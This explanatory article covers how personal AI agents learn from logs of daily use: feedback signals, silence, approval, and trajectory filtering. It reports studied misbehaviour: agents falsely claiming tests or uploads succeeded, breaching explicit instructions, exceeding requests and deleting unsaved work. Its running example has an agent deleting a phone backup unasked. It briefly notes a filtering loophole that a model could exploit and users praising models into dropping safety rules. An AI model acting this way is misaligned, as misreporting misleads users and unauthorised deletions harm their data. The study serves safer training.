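# How personal agents learn from daily use: feedback signals, trajectory filtering and the risks of training on unreviewed actions

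## What a personal agent records and which parts of it can learn

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person using that person's files, accounts and tools. Besides writing answers as a chatbot does, it can search a mailbox, fill in a form or move a file. Several large companies released personal agents in 2026. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes Meta's Muse, which sends emails and fills out web forms, and Google's Gemini Spark, which works in the background across Gmail, Drive and Calendar. OpenAI has Dots, and Anthropic has Claude Duet, which sends its user a morning briefing drawn from inbox and calendar, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. More than ten million people downloaded the Muse app in little over a month, according to a count by the data provider Sensor Tower cited in Hindustan Times'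 *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*.

A personal agent is built around a large language model, which produces commands in the same way it produces text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model the harness. It includes the tools the model can call, its memory, the limits on its permissions, and the loop that returns the result of each action to it. The harness usually keeps a log as well. Developers have begun to use these logs to improve agents, and what an agent can learn from a log depends first on what the log contains.

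### One task, line by line

Suppose a small-business owner gives an agent access to email, calendar and files, then asks it to sort the quarter's invoices and free some disk space. Agents already do similar work. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Cowork turns a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses and tidies a messy downloads folder. A trajectory is the full record of one task, including the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the user's replies. The trajectory for this task might run as follows.

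| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the quarter's invoices in folders by supplier, and for more disk space, because the laptop is nearly full. |
| 2 | The agent searches the mailbox for invoices. The mail tool returns 34 messages with attachments. |
| 3 | The agent saves the attachments, one folder per supplier. The file tool confirms 34 new files. |
| 4 | The agent lists the largest items on the disk. The tool returns an old phone backup of 41 GB and 6 GB of installers. |
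| 5 | The agent deletes both. The tool returns 47 GB of free space and no error. |
| 6 | The agent reports that it has filed the invoices and freed 47 GB. |
| 7 | The user thanks it, says the laptop is fast again, and adds that Hale & Co. and Northgate are the same firm under an old and a new name. |
| 8 | The agent merges the two folders. The tool confirms. |

A real log holds more than this on each line. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common format for such records, gives every step a number, a time and a source. The agent's steps can also include the model's name, its written reasoning, the exact arguments of each tool call and the observation it returned. Harbor later added a field for the ID of every token (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that developers could use the logs for training.

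OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that much of the research uses, keeps one such file per session, which is one continuous stretch of work between user and agent. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation on Hugging Face, the software trims old tool results from the model's input but not from the stored file, so anyone who trains on the file has to work out what was still in the model's input when it chose a given action.

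Neither the praise nor the correction in line 7 concerns the phone backup, and the user may not know that the backup is gone. Training that treats this trajectory as a success will count line 5 as part of it.

### How a model learns from a record

In machine learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action or token. Before line 5, the policy gave some probability to deleting the backup and some to asking first. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

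Fine-tuning on examples is the simplest kind of training. A developer picks records worth copying and adjusts the model's weights to make the agent's words and tool calls in those records more probable. This reinforces everything the agent did in them, including anything the developer failed to notice.

Reinforcement learning works from a score, the reward. The model acts, the reward arrives, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable and the others less so. Only the agent's own tokens take part: as *ECHO* (2026) sets out, tool results stay in view as context, but standard training does not push the model to produce them. A reward by itself doesn't show whether an attempt was better than usual, so a common family of methods has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts. In the plainest version in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), attempt *i*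 counts by its advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R},$$

its own reward minus the average of the group. If three attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1 while the other five earn 0, the average is 0.375. Each success then has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure one of −0.375.

Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by running a test. Otherwise, developers use a second language model as a judge, which scores an action given what followed it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score each action +1, 0 or −1 several times and takes the majority. Judges' scores need to be checked against human ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings of the same customer-service conversations and found that GPT-5.1 rated overall quality higher than people did, by 18% of the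 scale.

The model that produced the data also matters. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that the developer is training. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phone apps, compared two sources of data using the same algorithm and starting model. Replaying old trajectories brought no gain, while acting on real phones raised the success rate to 82.0%. According to the report, once the model's choices drift from the recorded ones, the recording no longer shows what the model's new choices would have led to.

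Records from other models can still be useful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied a different method to 14,000 logged conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The method raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality. Stale data may do less harm in conversation than on a phone, where every tap changes the next screen, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

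A developer can train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of retraining the whole model. The base model doesn't change, so removing the adapter restores the original behaviour. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

### Three places to keep a lesson

The correction in line 7 is worth keeping, and it could go into memory, a skill or the model's weights. Memory holds facts and experience, so it could record that Northgate used to trade as Hale & Co. A skill is a short written instruction, drawn from past work, that the harness adds to the prompt when it seems relevant. Here it might tell the agent to compare the tax number on an invoice with those already on file before opening a folder for a new supplier. Training the weights on many corrections of this type would make the model more likely to check for duplicates, in invoices and possibly in address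 books too, but the weights would not contain the note or the instruction itself.

Memory and skills are both text, but they need different upkeep. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes adding to memory without overwriting it, and requiring a new check each time a skill is rewritten. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes memory as a file of lasting facts and preferences plus a dated file of notes for each day. The model has no memory beyond what the agent saves to disk. A user can open these files and delete a line, which isn't possible with model weights.

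The places where an agent can learn also differ in speed. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, treat an agent as its weights and its skill library together. They note that a skill can be produced from a single failed conversation within seconds and applied to the next task, whereas a change of weights needs many trajectories and minutes to hours of computing. In their own system, weight changes lag by days or longer because training waits until enough data have accumulated. One of their sample skills, "confirm before destructive commands", would have changed line 5, but their software writes skills from failures, and nothing marks line 5 as a failure.

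In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) divides the agent differently, grouping memory and skills as "context" and counting the harness code as another part that can learn, since a programming agent can read old trajectories and propose changes to it. He also warns that new training tends to damage a model's existing abilities. An agent can improve through stored text alone. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts and corrections, reaching 2.6 times the single-attempt success rate of the same model with a fixed document store.

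Learning can happen in one user's own agent or in a model that many users share. Notes and skills suit an individual agent, while weights mostly belong to the shared model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out the awkward result that a single set of weights serves millions of people and cannot distinguish between them. A separate adapter for each user would avoid this problem, and Chase considers that possible but rare in practice.

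One likely reason is a shortage of data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) finds that one person seldom provides enough exploration for a system to learn from that person alone. Someone who sorts invoices once a quarter produces only four trajectories a year, while a company with a shared model may see thousands of similar tasks in a day. But the shared model then learns a compromise between users who file by supplier and users who file by month, and any mistake it learns affects all of them.

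### Why learn from use at all

Developers could train agents in the laboratory, and for the half of the problem that involves software they would lose little, because software is easy to imitate. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulated office programs. An agent trained in this simulation scored 64.7 on tasks across two applications and 34.5 on tasks across three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 when it was trained in the real environment. The simulation produced better results because its error messages were more detailed, pointing out, for example, that a meeting clashed with a lunch break.

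A personal agent's environment includes the person using it as well as the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train a programming model on live use at the software company Cursor because, as they write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Developers still try to simulate people because reinforcement learning takes a great many trials, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that each trial would otherwise take up somebody's time.

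Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulated users imitate people. They put 451 people through 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, scoring likeness to human behaviour and judgement from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated users cooperated too readily, gave all their information at the start, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake where people pushed back. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also finds that simulated users are more polite than people and more likely to ask questions. The 451 people in Zhou and colleagues' study were crowd workers playing customers from a script, so the researchers did not measure the gap between a simulator and someone whose own laptop is at stake, which could well be wider.

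The other reason to learn from use is that the data already exist. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that conversations with users are among the most abundant data language models produce, but that developers typically throw them away. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that such conversations come without labels, reference answers or rewards.

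### What the laboratory has and daily use lacks

Unlike laboratory training, daily use provides no known right answer, no repeated attempts at the same task, and no environment that the developer can reset.

On τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, a program compares the final state of a database with the correct state. A request like "free some disk space" has no predefined correct state, because the right answer depends on what the user would miss. Zhou and colleagues found the τ-bench score largely unrelated to the quality that people perceived, but the score is consistent and doesn't have to be inferred from a user's reaction, such as a thank-you.

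The method compares rewards from repeated attempts at the same task. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains programming agents, uses eight attempts per task. Two start from the beginning, and six branch off partway through those two, each in a restored copy of the environment. The user with the invoices asks only once, which gives a group of one. The average then equals the single reward, so $A_1 = R_1 - R_1 = 0$ and the agent learns nothing from the attempt. A developer who trains on daily use has to compare the reward with something else, such as rewards from other tasks or a judge's fixed scale.

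The lack of a reset has the widest consequences. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, define a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences, so a researcher can copy it, return it to any earlier state, or try the same action twice to see both outcomes. In deployment, a deleted phone backup stays deleted. They therefore argue that success needs a different measure. A laboratory can save the best version from training and discard the rest, so a model that peaks and then gets worse still counts as a good result. An agent that learns while it works does people's tasks even when it performs poorly, so it should be judged by its average performance over the whole period.

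Companies that train shared models on live use sit between these cases. They cannot reset a user's disk, but they can hold an update back and test it in a laboratory first. Learning from use then has five steps:

1. Collect signals, meaning anything in a trajectory that bears on the quality of an action, such as the correction in line 7 or the missing error in line 5.
2. Select the trajectories, or parts of them, that may serve as training data.
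3. Update the weights, the memory or the skills.
4. Test the changed agent on tasks with known answers.
5. Release it to users.

Jackson and colleagues complete such a round, which produces new weights, in about five hours. Notes can be updated much faster. Chase distinguishes agents that revise their memory afterwards, in a separate job over recent trajectories, from agents that write to it during a task. In the second case, a note can go from the first step to the last within a single session, without selection or testing in between.

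## Reading feedback from ordinary use

Learning from use starts with next-state signals, which are the user replies, tool results and other events that follow an agent's action. Some are evaluative, meaning that a developer can reduce them to a score, as with thanks or an error code. Others are directive, meaning that they show how the action should have been different, as when the owner of the invoices adds that Hale & Co. and Northgate are the same firm.

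Most measurements of these signals come from programming, because many programmers publish their work and some also publish their agent sessions. People seldom publish what an agent did in their mailbox, so the figures below apply to personal agents only by analogy.

### A public record of coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs a coding agent's work and links it to the code the developer commits (saves to the project). By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The 589 users had all chosen to turn on logging. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire.io's own repository, so the sample leans towards early adopters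 working on open-source code.

The researchers sort the user's prompts into four categories. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the direction ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without explaining what would be right ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says that something is broken ("I get a 404 now"). Everything else, such as a new task or a question, counts as non-pushback. They separately count interruptions, in which the user stops the agent mid-turn.

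In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. Many users seem to correct an agent several times before accepting a result, so these rates don't mean that half the work was bad. A language model rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success.

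The pushback rate also depends on the task. Prompts about the visual interface of a website or app drew pushback 74% of the time, so comparing two agents by this rate requires giving them the same mix of tasks. As the collection grew, the share of agent-written code that ended up in users' commits rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. Over the same months, the number of sessions more than tripled and Claude Code's share of them fell from 85%, so the increase may reflect better agents or a different mix of sessions.

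### What users say

A **rating**, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars, usually arrives at the end of an answer or task. It is easier to interpret than most signals because the user intends it as feedback, but it gives no reason and applies to the whole answer or task. Five stars for the invoice task would also apply to the deleted phone backup. Ratings can also teach an agent to flatter. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that asking for direct feedback can disrupt the user, which is one reason to look for feedback in ordinary replies instead. People also find it hard to agree on a single number. When two of Baumann and colleagues' annotators scored 90 sessions from 0 to 100, their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores, was only 0.50.

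**Thanks** come in the next message and show that the user liked what they saw at that moment, which is often only the agent's own report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 programming sessions, 5,785 of them from the earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by falsely claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded. This figure covers only false reports that someone caught, and a user who believes a false report may well thank the agent.

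Praise also comes from a skewed sample of conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 chatbot conversations and found that praise was rare, while complaints and requests for changes were common. They also found that in LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models, many of the requests that led to praise came from users who were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it further. A developer who trained on every praised answer would reinforce some of the answers given to these users.

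A **correction** is usually the most useful reply because it contains directive information. It often arrives in the next turn but may refer to something much earlier. Tang and colleagues give the example of an objection in turn 8 that makes sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. Corrections are misleading when the user has changed their mind. Under the SWE-chat scheme, "on second thought, skip the tests" is a correction, even if the agent wrote the tests because the user asked for them. Outright changes of goal seem to be a minority, since the SWE-chat researchers classed the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others.

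Incomplete requests are a more common problem. Tang and colleagues traced the misreading to an important gap in the request in 44.10% of the episodes where an agent misread what the developer wanted. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. If training only makes endless scrolling less likely, the agent learns one developer's taste, when the more general lesson would be to ask about missing details.

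A **repeated request** suggests that the first attempt failed, and Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as negative feedback. The repeat may come a minute later or in another session, where it's harder to connect to the original. The same words can also be a new task, as when the business owner asks for the invoices again next quarter. Only the record of what happened between the requests can show which it is. In one SWE-chat session, a developer asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

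### What users and tools do

An **interruption** arrives while the agent is still working, so it points to a narrower stretch of the trajectory than a later complaint does. It need not mean that the agent has done anything wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that the last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions was the one an agent makes when it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out, although this call made up only 0.1% of all calls. These users had read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted more often. Treating every interruption as a failure would therefore penalize agents with experienced users.

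**Kept and reverted edits** show what a user did with the work, even if the user wrote nothing about it. They can take minutes or days to appear. In SWE-chat, people deleted 29.8% of the code that agents produced before committing. The deleted code was usually unwanted. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the SWE-chat data and found user-made changes to the repository in 59.0% of sessions. Such an edit can be a directive signal without words, and a developer who reads only the chat will miss it.

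A kept edit is weaker evidence than a deleted one, because people keep things they haven't read. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where the user and the agent shared the writing. But commits from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, about three times the rate in the shared sessions (0.15). Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny. The same could be true when a user sends every email a personal agent drafts without changing it.

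**Tool errors** arrive within seconds and don't depend on anyone's mood. They show that a command failed, but failure is sometimes a normal part of learning how a system works, so punishing every error could make an agent reluctant to explore. Tang and colleagues found that faulty commands and tool calls accounted for only 2.87% of the episodes that drew objections. They report that agents corrected 20.21% of these themselves, which they attribute to the immediate feedback from the tools. The absence of an error is even less informative, because it shows only that the command ran, as it did when the phone backup was deleted.

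**Abandonment** can be detected only after a wait, and the developer has to decide how long that wait should be. Even then, the user may have given up in frustration, found the answer halfway through, or taken a break. Public collections can also miss abandoned sessions entirely. Entire.io, for example, never publishes the log if a user discards everything the agent did in a session. The average success score in SWE-chat is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that it would fall to 65.9 if such unpublished sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

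### From a reply to a label

Because 229,000 prompts are too many to read by hand, researchers use a language model to classify them. For each user's reply in SWE-chat, the model receives the conversation up to that point, the reply itself and the definitions of the four categories, with examples. It returns one category and a short reason. OpenClaw-RL's judge works in a similar way but returns a score. The earlier conversation matters because "change the button color to blue" is an ordinary next step unless the user had already asked for blue. The model's instructions for doubtful cases are to lean towards pushback if the reply contains words such as "undo" or "broken", and towards non-pushback if it reads like a separate next step. The measured pushback rate therefore depends partly on these instructions.

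To check the labels, two of the researchers refined the definitions together, then labelled 90 examples separately and discussed their disagreements. They compared the models with the resulting 100 agreed labels.

| Judgement in SWE-chat | Agreement between two people | Accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback or not | 94.4% | 79% |
| Pushback, all four categories | 88.9% | 67% |
| Type of user (precise corrector, vague requester, mind changer, other) | 78.9% | 69% |
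| What the prompt asks for (new code, debugging, explanation and so on) | 75.6% | 76% |

People agree with one another about pushback much more than Qwen3.5-9B agrees with them. GPT-5.4 was somewhat more accurate at detecting whether a turn contained pushback (83%, compared with 79%), but the researchers chose Qwen3.5-9B because it is much cheaper and every label requires reading a long transcript. An accuracy of 79% is a more serious problem for training than for statistics. If the model made mistakes equally often in both directions, the true pushback rate would be about 43%, close to the measured 46%, but about one in four of the turns labelled as pushback would contain none. A training method that uses each label as a reward would then punish the agent for many replies that were not complaints.

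*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found a similar pattern. A language model's judgements of which chatbot reply was better often differed from an expert's on single examples, but broadly matched those of crowd workers when averaged over many.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised feedback much better in short excerpts than in whole conversations. It recognised 69% of the feedback in excerpts that always ended in feedback, but only 36% in whole conversations, where 39% of what it marked as feedback was something else. The SWE-chat figures suggest that newer models do better, but a developer should still test a labelling model on complete sessions.

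Language models also tend to find complaints that nobody made. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract episodes of pushback, with supporting quotations from the conversation, and obtained 29,896. In many of them, the model had rated the agent's action as bad although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A second pass checked each claim against its quotations and removed 46% of the episodes. Two experts then reviewed a sample of 200 remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The model was less reliable at judging how much damage an episode had caused. It matched the experts' answer in 64% of cases, though the experts agreed with each other in only 71%.

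The question put to the judge matters too, because people agree much more easily on whether a user objected than on whether the user was satisfied. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, follow-up messages in ChatGPT that indicated satisfaction were more than four times as frequent as those that indicated the opposite. That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found little praise, but the ChatGPT figure comes from an automatic classifier of satisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that when the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations, human annotators barely agreed on the quality of an interaction. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.13, compared with 0.89 for pushback in SWE-chat.

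### What to do about silence

Users often send no reply that could be labeled. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered about 20,000 conversations for training and left out the roughly 6,000 that had no follow-up message. The two simplest ways to handle silence are to leave it out or to count it as success. An invented example shows how each affects the measured success rate.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks and succeeds at 80. Users thank it after a quarter of the successes and complain after half of the failures.

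| | Thanks | Complaint | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Failure | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

A developer who uses only explicit feedback sees 20 successes in 30 tasks, or 67%. One who counts silence as success sees 90 in 100. The truth is 80%, so the first rule makes the agent look worse than it is and the second makes it look better. More generally, if *p* is the true success rate, *t* the share of successes that earn thanks and *c* the share of failures that draw a complaint, the two rules give

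$$\text{explicit only} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)c}, \qquad \text{silence as success} = 1-(1-p)c.$$

The explicit rule gives the correct success rate only if users thank the agent as readily as they complain (*t* = *c*), and it gives too high a rate if they thank more readily. Counting silence as success gives too high a rate whenever some failures go unmentioned. It can also show improvement when the agent has not improved. If the agent still failed at 20 tasks in 100 but users complained about only a quarter of those failures, perhaps because the agent had begun to write more confident reports, the measured success rate would rise to 95%.

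The record alone can't be used to correct either rule, because it contains neither *t* nor *c*. The developer can estimate how many silent tasks succeeded by having someone check a random sample of them. In the invented case, 60 of the 70 silent tasks are successes, so a check of 20 would find about 17. Applying that proportion to all 70 gives 59.5 successes, and adding the 20 that earned thanks brings the estimate to 79.5%. An estimate from a small sample will often be off by several points, but the error is not systematic.

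Although 86% of the silent tasks succeeded, that figure doesn't show which ones, so labelling all 70 as good would put 10 failures among the training examples to copy. It seems safer to treat the outcome of a silent task as unknown until other evidence in the record, or a person's judgement, shows whether the task succeeded.

Silence is also more common after some failures than others. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to object in words when an agent breaks a rule or does more than they asked, but often fix small coding errors themselves without mentioning them. So *c* varies with the type of failure, and it is close to zero for failures the user never discovers. For these failures, counting silence as success almost always produces the wrong label.

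### Simulating users from recorded sessions

Recorded feedback, like the rest of an old trajectory, stops fitting once a new agent acts differently. For example, an objection to committing code too early does not apply to an agent that waited. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to solve this by inferring from the recording what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. After each turn by a new agent, a language model checks the agent's work against this list, decides which requests now apply, and writes the next message in the user's style.

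The researchers tested the simulator on 89 sessions, and a second language model scored how closely its replies resembled the real ones. The simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. The best competing simulator, which had the user's actual later messages in its instructions, scored 51.3 and 40.4. When the researchers paraphrased the sessions, the two simulators scored about the same.

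A harder test was whether the simulated user would react sensibly to new behaviour. The researchers ran each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. They scored each run by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, multiplied by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1},$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. An agent that needs less steering therefore scores higher. With a faithful simulator, the agent that avoids the old mistakes should usually win. It won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half, while the three competing simulators gave between 50.6% and 55.6%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Even so, in 52.2% of its runs, the new simulator asked at least once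 for work that the real user had never requested.

The researchers also asked 16 users of coding agents to contribute one of their own sessions. Each predicted how three agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns per agent with the agents' names hidden, and then ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. The most common lesson, which 12 participants drew, was that a smaller and cheaper model would have been enough. Thirteen agreed that the simulated user asked for things and reacted as they would, but participants marked only 49% of the individual replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on a point when they would not have. Participants found the replays recognisable and useful, but three turns are too few to show whether the simulated user would keep resembling them through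 a long task.

The main weakness for training is that Kim and colleagues assume users accepted everything they did not object to. This builds the rule that counts silence as success into the simulated user. Because the user in the invoice task did not object to the deletion of the phone backup, a simulator made from that task would let every future agent delete it.

### Satisfaction and permission

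Almost none of these signals show authorisation, which is the user's permission for a given action, as distinct from satisfaction with its result. Ratings, thanks, kept edits and silence reflect how the user sees the outcome, and an error code shows only whether a command worked. The business owner was pleased to have 47 GB of free space, but that doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to delete the backup.

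Objections are a partial exception, because a correction such as "I told you not to touch that folder" shows that permission was missing. An interruption or a revert can show this too if the user gives the reason. In Tang and colleagues' study, the most common problem was the agent breaching a developer's explicit instructions, which happened in 38.33% of episodes. The agent went beyond the request in 10.20%, with some overlap. Sometimes it took a question about the code as permission to change it. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit, for instance by deleting work the developer had not yet saved to the project. All of this evidence arrives after the action and depends on the user noticing the problem.

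Better evidence comes from before the action, in the user's instructions or their response to a request for approval. Even approval can be weak evidence. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests, and that the share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Turning on automatic approval formally gives the agent permission, but a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the user would have agreed to a particular deletion had they seen it.

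## Choosing which trajectories to learn from

The simplest way to train an agent on its own work is to fine-tune the model on the trajectories that ended well. The developer has the current model attempt many tasks, keeps the successful trajectories, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new model. Researchers often call the selection step rejection sampling. The rule or judge that decides which trajectories to keep is a trajectory filter.

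Fine-tuning on the kept trajectories raises the quantity

$$\sum_{\tau} k(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the collected trajectories, $k(\tau)$ is 1 if the filter keeps a trajectory and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the agent's action $a_t$ after everything that came before it, $h_t$. A rejected trajectory has no effect, so the model doesn't learn to avoid what went wrong in it. In a kept trajectory, every action has the same weight, so deleting the phone backup counts as much as filing an invoice.

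A good final result is weak evidence that an agent's steps were good. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work by running commands on a computer, finds that evaluations nonetheless concentrate on final outcomes, with uneven coverage of process quality, recovery from errors and control of side effects. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored both the results and the individual steps of 21 models on everyday office and household tasks. The correlation between process quality and success was 0.466, so either one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. In one run, the agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it found the answer by chance, and still received a perfect score for the result. A model trained on that run would learn the aimless searching along with the answer.

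### Rules and outcome checks

The filters that take the least work to run are rules that a program can apply, such as rejecting a trajectory that breaks off halfway or calls a tool that doesn't exist. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of its rules into the software that runs its agent, which analyses data files. The agent must link each basic factual claim to a value that its code has produced. The software rejects a claim without such a link, but it doesn't check the wording, so the agent could still describe a fall in sales as a rise. Rejection sampling and further rules left about 36,000 training examples.

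Simple processing can also fix misleading records. Stored logs often contain more than the model saw when it acted, as OpenClaw's untrimmed session files do. Jin and colleagues replay each kept trajectory through their software to recreate the shortened history that the model sees in deployment. Replaying a personal agent's trajectory in full would resend its emails, so the developer has to rebuild the model's input from the log instead. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut their recorded sessions at every point where the software had condensed the history, which turned 324 sessions into 1,240 training trajectories. They also mask tool calls that they can't convert to a standard format, so the model sees those calls as context but isn't trained to produce them.

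A filtering rule can be as simple as an age limit, as in MetaClaw, which discards outdated trajectories. But even simple rules can have side effects. When Cursor dropped invalid tool calls from its training data, it created a loophole the model could exploit.

An outcome check takes more work because somebody has to write a test or supply the correct answer. It also shifts the training data towards easy tasks. Gao and colleagues' agent trains other language models, and the outcome filter keeps a trajectory only if the resulting model measurably improved. Their collection included many difficult mathematics tasks, but attempts at these rarely produced an improvement, so the filter removed most of them. Gao and colleagues say this left their agent little to learn from for AIME 2025, a mathematics contest on which it later did poorly. Repeated rounds of filtering and training could increase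 the shift, because each round would give the agent more practice at what it already does well.

### Grading every step

A process reward model, which scores single steps of a trajectory, can catch some of what an outcome check misses. Wu and colleagues use a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) to give each turn four scores between 0 and 1. The scores measure whether the step serves the task (*goal alignment*), avoids waste (*efficiency*), draws on what the agent has already found (*information use*) and checks the agent's results (*verification*). Written examples of good and bad behaviour for each task guide the scoring. In a task that reconciles three sales files, the agent gets the top verification score if it checks that the matched and unmatched records add up to the total.

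The score for turn *t* is

$$s_t = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t),$$

with $g_t$ for goal alignment, $e_t$ for efficiency, $i_t$ for information use and $v_t$ for verification. Because goal alignment multiplies the rest, a well-executed step towards the wrong goal still scores close to zero. In one six-turn task, the agent had to find a university paper and calculate a volume from it. On the third turn it opened an irrelevant page and received 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. The other five turns scored between 0.63 and 0.94, and the average over the whole trajectory was 0.662.

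To test the scores as a filter, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 attempt tasks from three existing collections, which produced about 20,400 trajectories. A trajectory qualified if its outcome was correct and its average process score was at least 0.65. About 7,200 qualified, and the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on the 5,000 with the highest process scores. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 trajectories drawn at random from all those with correct outcomes. They then gave each model three attempts at each of 229 tasks.

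| Model | Passed at least once (untrained / random / filtered) | Average task score (untrained / random / filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26 / 34 / 44 | 0.285 / 0.326 / 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44 / 57 / 73 | 0.439 / 0.479 / 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52 / 67 / 86 | 0.505 / 0.551 / 0.637 |

Wu and colleagues don't give a unit for the passes, but they are probably counts of tasks. The largest of the three models has 86 passes, which would be 37.6% of the 229 tasks. That fits its average task score of 0.637, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar score (0.640) and passed 37.1%. A pass rate of 86% would put the model well ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 76.4% and helped to produce the training data. If the passes are counts, choosing trajectories by process score instead of at random gained between 10 and 19 tasks, or about 4 to 8 percentage points.

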